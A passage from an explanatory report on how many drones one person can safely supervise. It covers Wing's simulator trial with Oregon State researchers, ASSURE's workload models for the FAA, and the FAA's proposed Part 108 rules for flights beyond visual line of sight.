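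An early alert followed by an urgent one would have worked best in the October 2009 crash. The new crew might have put off the first while reading about the battle, but the second would have come while a turn or climb could still save the aircraft. At Creech the danger developed in about 20 seconds, so there was hardly time for one alert, and automatic recovery might have been the only reliable protection.

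## How many aircraft does one person supervise in practice, and what do the rules allow?

Two people still operate each Reaper in flight, while one pilot at a drone light show may be responsible for hundreds of small drones flying a routine that software planned in advance. Delivery drones and the escort drones planned for fighter aircraft fall between these extremes.

| Operation | People and aircraft | Where the number comes from |
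|---|---|---|
| Reaper | A pilot and a sensor operator for one aircraft | Normal operations |
| Small commercial drone in the United States | One pilot for one aircraft | Basic legal limit |
| Fighter with escort drones | One pilot, who is also flying, for eight | Example in a design study |
| Delivery drones | One pilot for 76 on average | Simulator trial |
| Drone light show | One pilot for hundreds | Normal operations |

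These numbers are for different jobs. A light-show pilot mainly decides whether it is safe to begin or continue and, unlike a Reaper pilot, makes almost no route or mission decisions once the show starts.

The fighter pilot would have the hardest combination of tasks, flying one aircraft while supervising drones. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a display that three researchers at the German Aerospace Center designed for this job with help from fighter pilots. Planning software assigns targets and times to the drones, and the pilot supervises the plan or chooses between alternatives. The display shows a plan's expected chance of success, how well it meets the mission's objectives and how risky it is. Icons stay grey when all is well and turn yellow or red when something goes wrong, and one of them shows the risk to the pilot's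 own aircraft.

Comparing two plans for eight drones itself takes a lot of attention, and the pilot would be doing it while flying. Ernst and colleagues had not yet tested the display with fighter pilots, although similar icons had done well in simulator studies with airline and drone pilots. The eight-drone example therefore illustrates the design but does not show how many drones a pilot could manage.

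### Seventy-six delivery drones

The best evidence on delivery drones comes from Wing, Alphabet's drone-delivery company. Adams and colleagues at Oregon State University tested Wing's pilots on its interface and simulator, and found that fleet size made no significant difference to workload. Seven pilots took part, but the researchers excluded one whose simulator had the wrong settings. The other six were men aged 28 to 45 who had supervised drones for just over three years on average.

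Each pilot did two one-hour sessions on the same day. In the first session, about 29 drones were in the air at a time, flying from 10 or 24 launch sites in an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas and Fort Worth. In the second session, the researchers aimed for 80 to 100 drones. The average was 90 in the first week of testing but 62 in the second week, and the researchers could not find out why. Both the area and the fleet were larger than the pilots were used to.

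The drones took orders, flew and delivered without help. The pilot's main decision was whether to pause the system, which stopped new departures while drones already in the air finished their deliveries. Pilots could normally also order drones to land at once, but this option was not available in the trial. In each session, one crewed aircraft came near the drones and later two did, but neither encounter required a pause. The weather then got bad enough that the correct response was to pause the system for the rest of the session.

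An algorithm used data from wearable sensors to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more means overload and below 20 means underload. Estimated workload averaged 28.5 and 29.4 with the smaller fleet and 29.2 with the larger one.

The pilots spent 57% of their recorded looking time on a display of crewed aircraft and 19% on the display of their own drones. They looked at their own drones for about 9.6 minutes per session with the larger fleet, compared with 11.4 with the smaller one. The time per drone, based on the average number in flight, fell from about 24 seconds to 8.

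This does no harm if the drones can fly safely without the pilot's attention. But no drone developed a fault in either session, so the trial cannot show whether a pilot with 76 drones would notice a failing one, or what would happen to the others while the pilot dealt with it.

Every pilot also supervised the smaller fleet first, and by the second session they knew the routine. Their own ratings of workload fell from 24 or 21 to 18 on the same scale, although the fleet had more than doubled. Practice could have hidden an increase in workload. Starting half the pilots on the larger fleet would have helped to separate the effects of practice and fleet size.

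The results from Adams and colleagues show that a large number of drones need not overload a pilot who has very little to do for each one. Their claim that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make a pilot perform worse is too strong, because they tested only six pilots and the trial included no faults.

### A change in the weather

The pilots answered 93% of the situation awareness questions correctly with the smaller fleet and 96% with the larger one, but the questions were easy to guess. In each ten-minute part of the session, the researchers asked which aircraft on the traffic display was the most erratic, and twice asked whether the pilot expected the system's status or operation to change in the next few minutes. When no crewed aircraft was approaching, they accepted any aircraft as the most erratic. "No" was nearly always the right answer to the other two questions.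 A pilot who named any aircraft and always answered "no" would have scored about 78%.

The weather change was a better test, because the pilot had to notice it and act on it. With the smaller fleet, four of the six pilots had not paused deliveries about two minutes after the change, and three still had not after more than five minutes. With the larger fleet, one of them was late again.

The delays more likely came from the way the weather was displayed than from overload. Estimated workload was near the bottom of the normal range, and the delays were more common with fewer drones. New weather appeared as a few changed characters in a line of coded text. The pilots spent only about 4% of their looking time on that display, although the researchers had told most of them roughly when to expect an update. The text replaced the live weather tools that Wing's pilots normally use, so delays in real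 operations may be shorter.

The delays support the view of Adams and colleagues that the number of aircraft is not the main influence on how well a pilot performs. But a slow response puts more aircraft at risk when the pilot supervises more of them. If a pilot takes five minutes to notice a strong wind, the wind threatens 76 drones in one case and 29 in the other.

The researchers planned a second phase to vary factors they expected to matter more, such as the area's size, geography and drone density.

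### Models of a hundred drones

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had already paid for a larger project on one person supervising several aircraft, which Adams and Sanchez also worked on. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) gives the results. The report is from ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA.

The team reviewed about 100 earlier papers and found no field study of missions like those companies were planning. The experiments used groups of 2 to 20 vehicles, and most participants had no remote pilot certificate. Few researchers had measured collisions, lost aircraft or breaches of airspace.

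The team then modelled a supervisor in IMPRINT Pro, which belongs to the same family of Army workload software that had wrongly predicted some of the Illinois results. The team had also planned a trial with people but dropped it in September 2021 because the modelling had grown and no suitable system was available.

By default, IMPRINT Pro adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone. The team thought this unrealistic for drones that need little help, and assumed instead that workload grows with the logarithm of the number. Adams and colleagues later wrote the formula as

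w = a(1 + r ln n)

In this formula, w is the workload, a is the workload of monitoring one drone, n is the number of drones and r sets how fast workload grows. For the Wing trial, r was set at 0.5. Going from 29 drones to 76 then raises this part of the workload by 18%. If each drone added the same amount, the increase would be about 160%.

The logarithm is an assumption about how efficiently people scan a display. It does not cover the time needed to help drones in trouble, which grows in proportion to the number of drones supervised if each has the same chance of needing help.

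The model's predictions did not match the sensor readings in the Wing trial. The model predicted an average workload of 78 with the smaller fleet and 92 with the larger one, well into overload, while the sensors gave about 29 for both. Adams and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model. They are probably right that its predictions were too high, since the pilots showed no sign of struggling. But the two measures of workload differ by a factor of about three, so a regulator should not set a limit from either alone.

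In ASSURE's delivery models, one person supervised up to 100 identical drones on separate deliveries. Workload depended most on how many drones the person was monitoring and how many took off together, though most of the effects were small. Shift and break length made no significant difference. This is only weak evidence that long shifts are safe, because the basic model did not include any decline in the supervisor's performance over time.

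ASSURE also modelled a supervisor whose mind wanders by cutting workload by 10% and increasing the time taken to scan the drones. A low workload figure in these models can therefore mean inattention. Workload measures had the same weakness in the experiment with four combat aircraft.

A model of a controlled burn gave a very different result from the delivery model, often predicting overload with only four drones. Some drones dropped small burning spheres along a ridge to start the fire, while others watched it. The drones had to coordinate, and the supervisor had to talk to people on the ground and adjust the plan. ASSURE suspected from field experience that the prediction was too high, but the difference between the two models fits the earlier finding that the job matters more than the number of drones.

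### Who deals with the drone in trouble?

ASSURE modelled three unexpected events in the delivery case: a lost command link, a mid-air collision and an emergency elsewhere in the airspace. In the best case, the supervisor immediately passed the affected drones to a specialist. In the worst case, the supervisor dealt with the event while still monitoring the other drones.

Handing off drones kept the supervisor's workload lower. An emergency in the airspace also reduced workload, because it put drones on the ground and left fewer to watch.

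ASSURE therefore proposed two jobs, which it did not model: a specialist to handle unexpected events over a large region, and a "watch supervisor" to check that the others were paying attention.

Industry experts told the team that each drone would have an unexpected event about once a week and would usually resolve it without help. If each drone flies 50 hours a week and one person supervises 100 in flight, there will be two events an hour. If the drones resolve nine out of ten, one reaches the supervisor every five hours on average. If each of those takes the supervisor five minutes, the chance that another arrives in that time is about 1.7%, so two will overlap about once every 300 hours, or several times a year for someone who works full time.

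Passing events to a specialist relieves the supervisor, but the events can then queue for the specialist. If 20 such supervisors each pass on one event every five hours, the specialist gets four an hour and is busy a third of the time, so about one event in three arrives while the specialist is handling another. A storm could bring dozens of events at once. The specialist would also be taking over a drone that somebody else had been watching, much as the new Predator crew did in October 2009.

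The models did not include simultaneous events, events that cause further events, or the work of handing over responsibility. They also left out take-off, landing and the backlog that builds up while a supervisor is distracted. ASSURE lists all of these as gaps and calls for trials with real aircraft and trained supervisors.

### One aircraft at a time

The basic US rule for small commercial drones sets the limit at one aircraft per person. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* (2016), nobody may work the controls, or act as remote pilot in command or visual observer, for more than one unmanned aircraft at a time. An operator who wants one person to handle more needs a waiver or some other approval from the FAA.

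The rule is easy to enforce and suits a drone that a person steers by hand, but it applies equally to a drone that can fly, avoid obstacles and land by itself.

ASSURE concluded in 2022 that researchers had to fill large gaps in knowledge before the FAA could lift this restriction. In August 2025 the agency proposed separate rules, which the industry calls Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight.

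### What Part 108 would change

The FAA's proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, covers low-altitude flights and the traffic-management services that support them. The agency's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* describes two kinds of approval. Lower-risk operations, including some package delivery, would need a permit, which the agency could issue quickly. Operations with larger, heavier or faster aircraft, or with bigger fleets, would need a certificate and a more thorough review.

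A company with a certificate would need an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety and security, and a flight coordinator. According to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, the flight coordinator oversees the aircraft much as a pilot would and can monitor several at once. The coordinator would not need a pilot's certificate. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that a pilot on board is responsible for controlling the aircraft, while automation is taking over much of that role on drones.

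The coordinator would also have few controls. *Part 108*, an account by the surveying company Woolpert, describes a simplified interface that needs very little input and is meant to reduce mental load. It also mentions duty-time limits and compulsory rest periods. A simple interface would rule out mistakes like the one at Nogales, where a lever had two functions, but it would leave the coordinator with fewer ways to rescue a drone that its automation could not save. The proposal therefore depends more on the quality of the automation than on the coordinator's skill.

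The proposal also limits fleet size. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists a limit of 50 aircraft for a demonstration permit, one for a recreational permit and none for flight tests. A fleet limit doesn't set how many aircraft each person supervises, because a company could assign 50 drones to one coordinator or divide them among ten. On the number per person, FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA would evaluate case by case any plans to fly multiple drones.

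Wing's pilots spent most of their time watching for crewed aircraft, on a display that relies on those aircraft to broadcast their positions. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* explains that, under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances. A coordinator using a display like Wing's could not see such an aircraft, so avoiding a collision would depend on the crewed aircraft's pilot spotting a small drone or on the drone's sensors. AVweb also mentions that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

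The final rule has missed the deadline of 1 February 2026 set by an executive order of June 2025. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* attributes the delay to a government shutdown and a further round of comments on technology for tracking and detecting aircraft. By law, the FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the rule. The White House office that reviews regulations has had it since 10 July. Pete Meachum, a senior official at the Department of Transportation, said the final text would be very close to what was already public, but the details could still change.

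### What would a company have to prove?

Under the proposal, the company would bear most of the burden of proof. According to DLA Piper, an applicant for a certificate would have to set up a safety management system, run a training programme that the FAA accepts and pass validation tests. This makes sense because the company knows its drones best and gains the most from a higher ratio, which is also why the FAA needs to decide what the tests must include.

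The two main pieces of research on delivery drones would leave important gaps if a company offered them as proof.

| | Wing trial | ASSURE's delivery models |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | Six pilots | None |
| Most drones per person | 96 | 100 |
| Length | One hour at a time | Whole shifts |
| Includes a drone in trouble | No | Yes |
| Includes several problems at once | Two crewed aircraft, but no faults | No |
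| Includes one event that affects many drones | Bad weather | Emergency in the airspace |
| Tests a handover to a colleague | No | Assumes it, without modelling the colleague |

Neither tested a person with two drones failing at once. If the drones cannot wait safely for help, that situation should limit how many drones one person supervises.

A small trial also cannot show that lapses are rare. If an operator misses an emergency with probability m, the chance of no misses in n independent emergencies is

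(1 − m)ⁿ

Suppose six pilots each face one emergency and all respond in time. A true miss rate as high as 39% would still produce that result 5% of the time. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, a company would need about 300 emergencies in a row without a miss.

A company could collect 300 emergencies in a simulator by adding faults to ordinary training sessions. But frequent faults would keep operators checking, as they probably did in the Illinois experiments. The results would be more realistic if the faults came without warning, late in a long, quiet session. The company would also have to count an emergency as missed if the operator noticed it but responded too late because another drone needed help first.
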